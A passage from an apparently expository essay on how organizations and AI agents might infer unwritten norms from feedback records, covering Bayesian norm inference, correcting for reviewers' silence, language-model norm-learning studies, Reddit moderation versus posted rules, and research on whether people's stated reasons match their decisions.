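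It also helps to observe people in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for noisy choice of this kind, demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, provided the reward function is the same in all of them. The refund record might allow a similar comparison if return postage became more expensive partway through. If support workers then refused more late requests for cheap items, cost was probably part of their standard. The comparison works only if the standard stayed the same, which the owner would have to assume or check.

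A third useful assumption is that colleagues share norms but not tastes. One support worker who makes an exception may just be generous. If twenty make the same exception, a shared norm becomes a more likely explanation.

### Weighing candidate rules with Bayes' rule

Bayesian norm inference combines these assumptions. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules and a *prior*, its initial degree of belief in each. After each observation d, it updates its belief in a rule n by

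$$P(n \mid d) \propto P(d \mid n)\,P(n)$$

An observation supports a rule if it is more likely under that rule than under competing rules. Sanctions (acts of punishment or disapproval) also count as observations.

Suppose the owner of the invented shop starts with a 50% belief that it has an unwritten rule against refunds after day 40. Support workers refuse 90% of requests for these late refunds if the rule exists and half if it doesn't. Three refusals in a row raise the owner's belief to 85%. A support worker then grants a refund on day 43, which lowers the belief to 54%. But a manager rebukes the worker. If managers rebuke 30% of such refunds when the rule exists and 2% when it doesn't, the rebuke raises the belief to 95%. If the manager had let the refund pass, the belief would have fallen to 45%.

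People seem to reason in roughly this way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and an onlooker either asks the diner to return it or says nothing. The other is about litter. Participants thought a norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after a reprimand. Tan and Ong calibrated several Bayesian models on some participants' judgments and compared the models' inferences with other participants' conclusions. For the litter story, the best model had a correlation of 0.93 with those conclusions, against 0.77 for a model that included personal desires but no norms. The tray story was less conclusive because the model without norms did as well as one of the models with norms.

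A rebuke is strong evidence only if the learner can recognize it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) gives the example of a car horn, which a driver may use to scold another driver or to warn of danger. Drivers can usually tell which is meant from the context. In a code review, "Why did you do it this way?" can also be a criticism or a question, but the record may not include the context needed to tell which.

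In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) tested whether software could learn norms just by watching. In their simulated world, agents gather apples beside a river that gets dirty. The norms included staying off other agents' apple patches and, for agents in the cleaner role, cleaning the river when it was more than 30% polluted. Without any sanctions to learn from, a learner with 68 candidate norms watched three experienced agents who followed five of them. After 300 steps, it had adopted 83% of the real norms on average. Earlier methods without explicit rules needed millions of steps.

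The learner had also adopted many norms that did not exist. Only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through, so longer observation brought in false norms along with true ones. One cause was that the agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got very dirty. The learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% polluted, and concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. It also judged each candidate norm separately, so it often adopted several overlapping versions of the same rule. And it underestimated a real norm, that farmers should pay the cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner's belief in that norm averaged only 40%.

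Feedback records could easily lead to the same mistakes. A team that has never needed a certain software library will have much the same record as a team that bans it. A rule that everyone accepts but few have time to follow, such as writing documentation, may look as if it didn't exist.

The researchers had also put the true norms on this learner's list of candidates, an advantage that an organization usually lacks. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018), a robot builds its own rules from a small vocabulary of conditions, such as an object's owner, color or location. When a person forbids an action, the robot looks for a general rule that covers the case, and adds conditions until the rule no longer covers many actions that people have allowed. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the robot adds an exception.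 It can also use known rules to learn facts. If it has a rule against throwing away things that belong to someone, and a person stops it from throwing away a can, it infers that the can probably has an owner.

The robot depends on people to tell it what is allowed as well as what is forbidden. Most feedback records show much more clearly what reviewers objected to than what they approved of.

### What silence does to the training data

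Suppose a team reviews 1,000 files, of which 100 break a norm. Reviewers comment on only 40 files, all of which break the norm. Of the 960 files without a comment, 60 (6.25%) also break it. If developers treat every uncommented file as an example of compliance, those 60 will train the model to accept violations.

Even 6.25% can have a large effect on the model's behavior. If nothing in a file shows which violations the reviewers will mention, the best possible model gives each violation a 0.4 probability of receiving a comment. Software that posts a comment only when the probability exceeds 0.5 will then never post one. It will still agree with the reviewers on 96% of files, so the failure would not be visible in a simple accuracy score.

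The training data for Google's AutoCommenter is missing comments that reviewers could have made. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes training the tool on human comments that linked to a best-practice document. Of the files in the data, 85% had exactly one such comment. When the researchers examined predictions that counted as wrong, they found that several comments would often have been justified. Reviewers may leave out the link, mention a repeated problem once and expect the author to fix it everywhere, or not know the practice. The missing comments therefore distort the test scores as well as the training.

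Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, offer a correction. Let y = 1 if a file x breaks the norm, and s = 1 if a reviewer comments on it. Reviewers never comment on clean files in this example, so

$$p(s=1 \mid x) = p(s=1 \mid y=1, x)\;p(y=1 \mid x)$$

If reviewers comment on every violation with the same probability c, the first term on the right is just c, and

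$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(s=1 \mid x)}{c}$$

In the example, c is 0.4, so the corrected probability for a violation is 0.4/0.4 = 1. Lowering the threshold for posting from 0.5 to 0.2 would have the same effect.

The team still has to find c. If it is always clear from a file whether it breaks the norm, the team can average the model's predictions over commented files left out of the training data. It can also ask someone to check a random sample of uncommented files. In a sample of 320, about 20 should be violations, which implies that reviewers missed about 60 in all.

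The correction depends on Elkan and Noto's explicit assumption that the labeled examples are a random selection of the positive ones. Reviewers may not choose which violations to comment on at random. At Google, for instance, newer developers received far more comments per change. Suppose newcomers commit half of the 100 violations, and reviewers comment on 60% of those but only 20% of the violations by long-serving staff. The total is still 40 comments. If the model can distinguish newcomers' code from other code, it predicts 0.6 for newcomers' violations and 0.2 for the others. Averaging its predictions over the commented files gives c = 0.5, and dividing the two predictions by c gives 1.2 and 0.4. A probability of 1.2 is impossible, so the team should at least notice that something is wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the software would catch every violation by a newcomer and none by anyone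 else.

This is hard to correct because, according to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods either estimate a separate chance of being labeled for each positive example or make restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose. A team could estimate those chances for a few groups of files by checking a sample of uncommented files from each, but it would have to redo some of the reviewing.

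Repeated silence from reviewers can also be useful evidence. If reviewers comment on 40% of violations, their silence on one file is only weak evidence that its coding style is acceptable. If the same style appears in ten files and nobody comments on it, the chance of that silence would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%, if the style were a violation. This assumes that someone read all ten files and that the reviewers decided independently. Silence on ten files read by one person who doesn't care about style would be much weaker evidence.

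### Do language models copy the norm or everything around it?

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can pick up an unwritten norm from other agents' conversations. They used 48 arbitrary norms so that the models could not already know them. Some were simple requirements for a message, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or using fewer than 30 words. Others required invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and".

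In each test, a newcomer joined two established agents to discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of debate on each. The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and the established agents were GPT-5-nano models that enforced the norm. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the other agents shared their reasoning. If not, they replied only "No response." This gave the newcomer an incentive to learn the norm, because seeing the others' reasoning improved its answers. The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the test went on.

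Memory of earlier debates was not enough for the newcomer to follow the norms reliably. Its accuracy stayed below 30% even with a record of the last ten debates in its input. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also mostly failed to follow the norms with the same record. However, the comparison slightly disadvantaged the memory approach, because the instructions encouraged the newcomer to re-establish dialogue if others would not engage but did not mention that a hidden norm might be the reason.

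Wynn and colleagues then added a second model to edit the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs, which they call normative modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match patterns in past conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in words, then edits the message to follow it |
| Theory of Mind | Keeps track of what each agent seems to believe the norm is, and revises its own guess |
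| Contrastive | Compares accepted messages with ones that the others refused to answer |

The modules helped considerably. Direct Edit did best overall, producing messages that followed the norm about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model tested, but only 12% with GPT-5-nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Norms that needed one small insertion were the easiest, at 61% on average, and norms that required an exact count were the hardest, at 17%. Some of these failures may be errors of execution, since a model can correctly identify that "true" must appear exactly twice and still write it the wrong number of times.

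In the next experiment, individual agents had quirks unrelated to the norm. One agent might write in lowercase, for example, and another might use a lot of exclamation marks, but no agent refused to answer a message that lacked these habits. The better a model followed the norm, the more it copied the quirks, and many models copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case, where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the module's written description of the norm included quirks as well as the bolt, namely a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

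The copying may be less serious than it looks, for two reasons. Wynn and colleagues counted a message as copying if it contained any of several quirks, so quirks had more chances to appear than the single norm did. The researchers also told Direct Edit to make messages consistent with the patterns in past conversations, so copying quirks followed its instructions. The second reason does not apply to Contrastive, whose instructions asked for the smallest rule that would explain the refusals. Contrastive and Theory of Mind still copied quirks, though less than Direct Edit did.

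Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a downside. To see whether the models would do the same, the researchers limited messages to 200 words, told the models about the limit, and added wordy quirks, such as opening with a 14-line sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. Accuracy and norm-following both dropped steeply for nearly all modules and models. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the quirks even though this made them worse at following the norm and answering the question. This is likely, especially since the models that copied most had the largest drops. But the sonnets and long lists also filled the conversations the models were learning from, which may have made a small norm harder to notice.

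*Reading the Room* tests what a small model, in the role of newcomer, infers from conversations in its input. It does not test fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a feedback record could well copy quirks too, because the cross-entropy loss rewards the model for reproducing anything predictable, whether or not a reviewer would enforce it. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

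### Evidence that models can ignore irrelevant habits

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) had a more encouraging result with stronger models. The study placed a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine other agents and one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving only by the left door. Whenever anyone broke the norm, a red X that everyone could see appeared on them. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks using whatever it believed the norm to be.

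The researchers took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that drew no sanction. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked norms that the model found easy, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models simply copy whatever they see.

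The type of feedback may explain some of the difference. In *NormGym*, the red X appears right after the offending move, so the newcomer knows which action caused it. In *Reading the Room*, "No response" applies to an entire message, and any feature of the message could be the cause. Feedback records contain both types. A code review comment on a particular line is more like the red X, while a refund request marked "refused" without explanation is more like "No response". The models also differed greatly in strength, so the two studies cannot show which factor matters more.

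Most of the norms in *NormGym* were difficult for the models. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of tests, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm outright, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. This is a good reason for an organization to write down a norm whenever someone can.

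The models learned most from being sanctioned themselves, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, but dropped it only after being sanctioned itself. Every violation in *NormGym* draws a sanction, so a single unsanctioned case should have been enough to reject the rule. This suggests that agents may struggle to learn norms from feedback records, which consist entirely of other people's cases. An agent that also gets corrected on its own work during a supervised trial may learn faster.

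Li and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to find norms. The best of four training methods raised its score on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others. This training was meant to help with norms in general, whereas an organization that fine-tunes a model on its record wants it to learn one particular set. Neither team fine-tuned a language model on a single community's past decisions and checked whether it had also learned the quirks.

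## How far do enforced norms differ from written rules?

An agent can infer an enforced norm correctly and still contradict the organization's written policy. How often that would happen depends on how far practice has moved from the written rules. Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where many subreddits post their rules and researchers have collected millions of removed comments.

### Unwritten norms and unenforced rules

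Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 100 large subreddits to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran all 100 classifiers on the same 2.8 million removed comments to predict which subreddits would have removed each one. If at least 96 classifiers predicted removal, they treated the comment as breaking a norm of nearly all of Reddit. To find local norms, they looked for comments that one subreddit or a group of similar ones would remove and the others would keep. Software sorted the comments into 100 topics, and three people read ten comments from each and tried to name the norm.

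The researchers identified 8 norms that applied in almost every subreddit, 21 shared by groups of subreddits and 15 specific to single subreddits. Some matched posted rules, but the researchers wrote that far more did not. For example, moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that used Wikipedia links to support an argument, although no written rule forbade this.

These norms are interpretations of classifiers' predictions, which were often wrong. The average F1 score was 0.71. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged, and a perfect score is 1. One supposed norm, in a group of 43 subreddits, is against "excessive hedging". It seems unlikely that moderators in all 43 objected to cautious wording. They may have been shutting down arguments, where people often hedge. For 32 of the 100 topics, the three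 readers could not name a norm.

In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) collected removals in which a moderator had publicly cited a rule by its number or exact words. The data covered 3,234 subreddits with 24,916 rules. Posted rules were spread fairly evenly over nine types, including formatting, spam and hate speech, but 55% of the removed comments had broken rules on incivility or hate speech. Park and colleagues concluded that most rules are not enforced, and that enforcement of some types, such as incivility, varies greatly between communities.

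The first conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The dataset contains about 41,000 removals, or fewer than two per rule, and the researchers searched only each moderator's 500 most recent comments. Moderators could regularly enforce a rule without citing it in such a small sample. A rule that everyone obeys would also look unenforced. The sample understates tacit norms, because it leaves out every removal for which the moderator cited no rule.

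When moderators cite a rule, it may only be the closest one available. The gaming subreddit r/classicwow had eight rules, none specifically about harassment, so its moderators cited the civility rule when they removed harassing comments.

Vague rules make it harder to measure how far enforcement differs from what is written. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a study of Reddit's rules from 2011 to 2023, found some in legalistic language, such as "Do not post users' personal information", and others as loose as "don't be a dick". When three people sorted a sample of rules by type, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A moderator who removes a comment under a rule like "don't be a dick" has to decide what the rule means, so there is no clear text to compare the decision with.

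### How a classifier can score a phrase

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to extract moderators' criteria in human-readable form. They combined the removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected with an equal number of comments that had stayed up. They trained one classifier for each of 97 subreddits, using BERT, a small Google language model from 2018.

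An ordinary classifier scores a whole comment, so it is hard to tell which words mattered. Kim and colleagues' classifier has to score pieces. During training, software picks a random run of words from each comment and separates it from the rest. "You asked a stupid question" might become "stupid" and "You asked a ___ question". The model scores each piece without access to the other. Let s(t) be the amount by which piece t's score for "removed" exceeds its score for "kept". The model adds the two results and predicts

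$$P(\text{removed}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(t_1) + s(t_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss between these predictions and what the moderators did. The random cuts vary in length, so the model has to learn useful scores for short phrases as well as long passages. After training, the researchers can give it a phrase on its own:

$$P(\text{removed} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(t)}}$$

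For instance, if "stupid" scored 1.5 and the rest of the comment scored −0.5, the model would give the whole comment a 73% probability of removal and the word alone 82%.

To build a table of criteria, Kim and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of 60 subreddits and kept the passages that scored highly. They broke these into phrases of one to nine words and selected the 10,000 most common phrases of each length. Every subreddit's classifier then scored every phrase, including phrases that came from other subreddits. Here are four of the results:

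| Phrase | Average | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "Trump" | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "Tesla" | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| "holy shit" | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

"Russian" scored high in r/politics because users at the time were accusing each other of being Russian spies, according to Kim and colleagues.

The scores overstate how often moderators remove such comments. Half of the training comments had been removed, but Kim and colleagues put the usual share on Reddit at about 5%. A score of 0.96 means odds of removal of 24 to 1 in the balanced sample. Multiplying by 5/95 to adjust for the usual share gives odds of about 1.26 to 1, or a 56% chance of removal. By the same calculation, a score of 0.84 becomes a 22% chance, so most comments containing that phrase would stay up.

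### What the phrase scores revealed

In r/Games, the names of games and companies, such as "Sonic" and "Nintendo", had unusually high scores. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed them for criticizing game companies. No common rule, such as "be civil" or "no low-quality posts", would predict these removals. Place names such as "Utah" also scored highly, which the researchers attribute to strict enforcement of the ban on off-topic comments. The table therefore seems to reflect both an unwritten norm and unusually strict enforcement of a written one.

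A written rule can be mistaken for an unwritten norm. In r/fantasyfootball, harmless-looking phrases such as "should I use" and "thinking about starting" predicted removal. The subreddit has a rule against separate threads about a user's own team, and people asking for advice on their team would use these phrases. Kim and colleagues could not confirm that this rule explained the removals, because their data did not show which thread a comment came from.

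The word "mod", short for moderator, had an average score of 0.68 and scored above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. To see whether the classifiers were reacting to criticism of moderators or just to the word, the researchers had language models write 50 comments that mentioned mods without criticizing them. Of the 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50 comments. An agent that relied on one of those 16 would probably remove polite requests for a moderator's help.

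Kim and colleagues suggest that some communities may tolerate little discussion of moderators. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained "mod". But this appears to be a share of the balanced data. If so, 90% corresponds to only about 32% at Reddit's usual removal rate, and most mentions would be acceptable even in those subreddits.

The table also gives separate scores to kinds of rudeness that a civility rule groups together. Direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84, while condescending phrases such as "you should have" averaged 0.56. One subreddit scored much lower than others for intrusive advice, perhaps because its members come for advice. Two communities could post the same "be civil" rule and enforce it quite differently.

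### Does reading the rules help a model predict removals?

Kim and colleagues also compared BERT, fine-tuned on each subreddit's past removals, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), given either the subreddit's name or its official rules. They tested all versions on 100 comments per subreddit. The table gives the average F1 scores and the scores for five subreddits where the fine-tuned model did much better.

| Subreddit | BERT, fine-tuned on removals | ChatGPT with name | ChatGPT with rules |
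|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 97 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| r/fantasyfootball | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| r/Games | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| r/conspiracy | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| r/churning | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| r/DIY | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The researchers offer two explanations for why the rules did not help on average. The first is that about 70% of violations are things like incivility, hate speech and spam, which ChatGPT already recognizes as unacceptable. They cite Park and colleagues for this figure, but that study's figure is 55% and covers only incivility and hate speech. Adding spam brings the total to roughly two-thirds, so the explanation still holds. The second is that moderators' criteria for more specific rules often cannot be inferred from the official text. This is consistent with the large gaps that remain for r/fantasyfootball and r/Games even with the rules.

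A third explanation is that ChatGPT answered a different question in each test. When given the name, it had to predict whether moderators would delete the comment, but when given the rules, it had to judge whether they prohibited the comment. Moderators miss some violations and remove some comments that break no rule, so even someone who applied the rules perfectly would mispredict some removals. The change of question could easily account for a drop of 0.02.

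The figure of 0.70 is also less impressive than it looks, because flagging every comment would score 0.67 if half the test comments were removed ones and F1 was calculated for removals. The study also reports AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen removed comment a higher score than a randomly chosen surviving one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50. ChatGPT scored 0.72 with the name and 0.63 with the rules, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.90. The fine-tuned model's lead on this data is therefore larger than the F1 scores suggest.

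Some of that lead may have nothing to do with norms. The removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017, but the surviving ones come only from October and November 2016. A classifier could therefore have learned to label any comment about a summer news story as removed, a clue ChatGPT didn't have. The researchers may also have given ChatGPT rules that moderators wrote years after the removals, since they collected the rules through Reddit's API.

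*Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) matched 19,016 removed comments to the rules in force at the time, using public moderation logs from Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit. The paper's system, ModQ, takes a comment and the community's full list of rules and identifies which rule applies, if any. When training one version of ModQ, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules and sometimes deleted one, so that the system could not simply memorize which rule number a community usually enforces.

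The best version of ModQ predicted removals slightly better than a classifier based on Park and colleagues' design, which gets the community's name but not its rules (0.86 against 0.83 on a version of F1). This suggests that written rules add a little when a model also learns from enforcement, though the two systems differ in other ways. Both did worse on communities and rules absent from their training data. ModQ's results can't show how common unwritten norms are, because Samory and colleagues kept only removals they could match to a posted rule.

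A more recent study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), suggests that much of what moderators enforce can be put into words. On removals from r/Jokes, criteria stated in words scored 0.904, compared with 0.923 for a combined model. The study also notes that analyzing several communities together can make their norms seem more tacit than they are, because differences between the communities get counted as something words cannot capture. Researchers may be able to state a norm that moderators have never posted, so the r/Jokes result is stronger evidence against the idea that enforced norms cannot be put into words than against the idea that many of them are unwritten.

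GPT-4o is now an old model. Alipour and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5 Mini, but gave every model the rules, so their results do not show what the rules add. A fair test would give current models the same question with and without the rules, and include the conversation around each comment.

### Rules that people break freely and punish selectively

A rule that moderators rarely enforce may be one they save for people they want to punish, even though it looks like an abandoned rule in the Reddit studies. *Doesn't everybody jaywalk?* (Wylie and Gantman, 2023) uses the term "phantom rule" for a written rule that people often break and authorities rarely enforce, such as a jaywalking law.

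They first created such a rule in a game. Participants watched one player, the allocator, split five points with another player in each of five rounds, then decided whether the game was valid. The written rules banned offers of a fraction of a point, but participants learned that previous observers had usually let these pass. Every allocator made one fractional offer. Some were generous and kept an average of 1.3 points per round, while others kept 3.9, which the rules allowed. The other players were simulated, though the 409 participants in the analysis believed they were real.

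Participants were more likely to declare the game invalid when the allocator was selfish than when the allocator was generous, even though they believed this would cost them a bonus. The odds of letting the game stand were about 42% lower with a selfish allocator. The violation was the same in both cases, so participants were using the rule on fractions to punish selfishness.

Wylie and Gantman found a similar effect with real laws. In one story, a man uses marijuana in a park after either politely asking a stranger for the time or trying to provoke the stranger. Across six stories like this, the estimated probability that participants wanted the police to approach the offender was 60% if he had also broken a social norm and 44% if he had not. Participants also judged the minor offense itself morally worse when he had broken a norm.

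The evidence that this happens only with phantom rules is weaker. A follow-up compared them with laws that people take more seriously, such as the ban on cocaine. Bad manners made phantom offenses seem more wrong but had no such effect on serious ones. For judgments of punishment and blame, the effect of bad manners did not differ significantly between the two kinds of law (p = 0.061). Participants already wanted to punish serious offenses severely, which left little room for an increase.

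Selective punishment leaves a misleading record. Suppose the invented shop also has a written rule that returned items must be in their original packaging. Of 400 customers who return items without it, support workers refund 380 and refuse 20, 15 of whom had been rude. Each refusal correctly cites the packaging rule, so anyone who checks only the refusals against the policy will find nothing wrong. The pattern appears only when someone compares them with the 380 refunds. A model trained on the conversations could learn to refuse rude customers and give packaging as the reason, a norm the owner never approved and might be embarrassed to see written down.

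### Should an agent follow the text or the practice?

Past practice often includes exceptions that the people who wrote a rule missed. Whoever wrote the shop's 30-day limit may not have thought about a lamp that stops working on day 33. Support workers who handled such cases granted the refund, but an agent that had only the written rule would refuse it.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, discuss "policy-as-prompt" moderation, in which a platform puts its written policy into a model's input and has the model apply it. They argue that moderation has always involved more than applying a text. Moderators discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and adjust as a community's norms change, and the same words can mean different things in different communities. The paper also points out that models do not reliably follow a policy supplied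 this way, partly because the model's developer has added instructions that take priority.

Neumann and colleagues' argument against relying on text alone does not support training an agent on old decisions. They also object that AI "can only look backward", and a feedback record contains only past feedback. They want people to keep deciding what the norms mean. An agent that copies last year's removals would take that work away from moderators, just as one that applies the rulebook would.

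Written rules have an authority that habits lack because someone responsible approved them, and the people they affect can read them, rely on them and cite them in an appeal. If an agent in r/Games kept removing criticism of game companies because moderators used to remove it, a user who complained would have no rule to dispute, and no one would have to defend the policy. Past practice also doesn't prove good judgment, since the shop's practice includes refusing rude customers as well as making sensible exceptions.

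Those who favor following practice reply that people also rely on what an organization tolerates. An agent that enforced every phantom rule would follow the text but still surprise everyone. Suddenly enforcing a neglected rule is a change of policy, even if the rule's wording stays the same. In another of Wylie and Gantman's experiments, people rated the legitimacy of laws such as the one against jaywalking at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.0 for laws such as the one against drunk driving.

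Written rules can also stop being public when an organization gives them to a model. Neumann and colleagues warn that moderators may keep the model's instructions secret so that users cannot evade them, and may reword the rules so that the model does not misread them. Users could then appeal only to published rules that differ slightly from the ones being enforced.

The argument for following the written rule is stronger where the rule is clear and people depend on it, but an owner can still use the record to find exceptions worth adding to the rules. The shop's owner could adopt the exception for faulty items, reject the one against rude customers, and either repeal the packaging rule or announce that the shop will now enforce it. Each decision would then have someone's approval and be open to challenge. The agent would probably also follow the norms better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in *NormGym*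 when given the norm.

That approach fails for standards that nobody can spell out. A moderator who enforces "don't be a dick" may have no better wording, in which case past decisions are the only detailed guide to what the rule means. For such cases, Neumann and colleagues seem right to recommend that the model only assist, and that a person make the decision and answer for it on appeal.

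## Do reviewers' comments show what drove their decisions?

A reviewer's explanation of a decision is a natural place to look for the reason behind it. The owner of the invented shop would probably start with what support workers wrote when they refused late refunds. Moderators seldom record reasons, but code reviews contain many comments, which systems such as Kleene and Bugbot learn from. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested such explanations by comparing them with the pattern in people's decisions.

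### Comparing reported weights with captured ones

The usual method is *policy capturing*. A researcher shows a judge many cases described by the same features, then uses regression to estimate how much each feature affected the judgments. If X_j is the value of feature j, the judge's rating Y is

$$Y = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j X_j + \varepsilon$$

The weight β_j is the change in the rating when feature j increases by one unit and the others stay the same, and ε is the part of the rating that the weights don't explain. The judge also reports their own weights, for instance by dividing 100 points among the features, and the researcher compares the two sets.

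A support worker might give 60 points to whether an item is faulty and 10 to its price. If faulty and working items at the same price are refunded at nearly the same rate, while cheap items are refunded much more often than expensive ones, the worker's report does not match the decisions. This comparison is harder in an ordinary record because features tend to go together. If the faulty items are also the cheap ones, regression cannot show which feature the worker responded to.

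The idea behind this method is the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, in which a judge cannot observe a quality directly and has to infer it from *cues*. A support worker can't see whether a customer is honest, but can see how detailed the customer's story is and how many items the customer has returned before. Each cue has one relationship to honesty and another to the worker's judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the standard formula for accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth:

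$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Here R_e measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and R_s measures how well one predicts the judgments. G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions, and C is the correlation between their errors. Across 259 tasks from 78 papers, accuracy averaged 0.55 and R_s averaged 0.80.

When reviewers set the standard themselves, there may be no separate truth to compare their judgments with, in which case only the judge's side of the model applies. An R_s of 0.80 means that fixed weights on the cues account for 64% of the variation in a judge's ratings. The rest may come from cues the researchers left out, more complicated ways of combining cues, or inconsistency. Inconsistency is also why a regression model of a judge can outperform the judge.

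Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, used policy capturing to study two stockbrokers. He invented 128 companies with different combinations of 11 factors, such as dividend yield and earnings trend, to keep the factors from overlapping. The brokers rated each from 1 (strongly recommend not buying) to 9 (strongly recommend buying). Broker A had chosen the factors himself as the minimum he needed and had given an elaborate rationale for each, but only six had a significant effect of their own on his ratings. He had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, yet the correlation between their ratings was only 0.32.

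When Slovic asked the brokers to divide 100 points among the factors, Broker A's answers were very close to his captured weights and Broker B's were less accurate. But neither broker's answers fitted well when Slovic instead measured importance by the share of variance each factor explained. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer the first measure, because he thought experts should have some insight into their own weighting. He may be right, but if the good match is a reason to choose the measure, it can't also be evidence that experts have that insight.

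Later studies of self-insight also gave mixed results. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that people have real but partial insight into how they weigh different factors, and that how much they appear to have depends on how it is measured. For this it cites work by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein from 1971 and *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992).

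### Are reported reasons only plausible guesses?

Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people also claim to know more about the causes of their judgments than they can. In their view, someone explaining a judgment considers what would plausibly lead to it rather than looking back at how they made it. People asked why they liked a pair of nylon stockings, for example, may mention the knit or the weave but not the stockings' position on the table, even if the position influenced them.

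The paper describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she spilled coffee during the interview, mentioned a serious car accident, and told the reader they would meet her. Participants rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then reported how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had not read the file, predicted what the effects would be.

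Participants' reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94 for intelligence, −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The outside observers did about as well as the participants on every rating, and the two groups gave very similar answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what affects what. On this account, people give accurate reasons when the real influence is one anybody would expect.

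*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this conclusion. It argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, that participants may have been responding to hints about what the researchers expected, and that the comparison with observers is confounded. Participants and observers could agree simply because both are right, as they were about intelligence. The statistics are also thin, because each correlation compares average answers about only five details. These averages cannot show whether a particular participant knew that she was unusually forgiving about the coffee.

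Newer evidence is more favorable to people's explanations. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, as someone does when comparing homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to infer the process from the choices. The accuracy of participants' descriptions varied but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Participants also did better than informed observers, which is the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed for genuine awareness.

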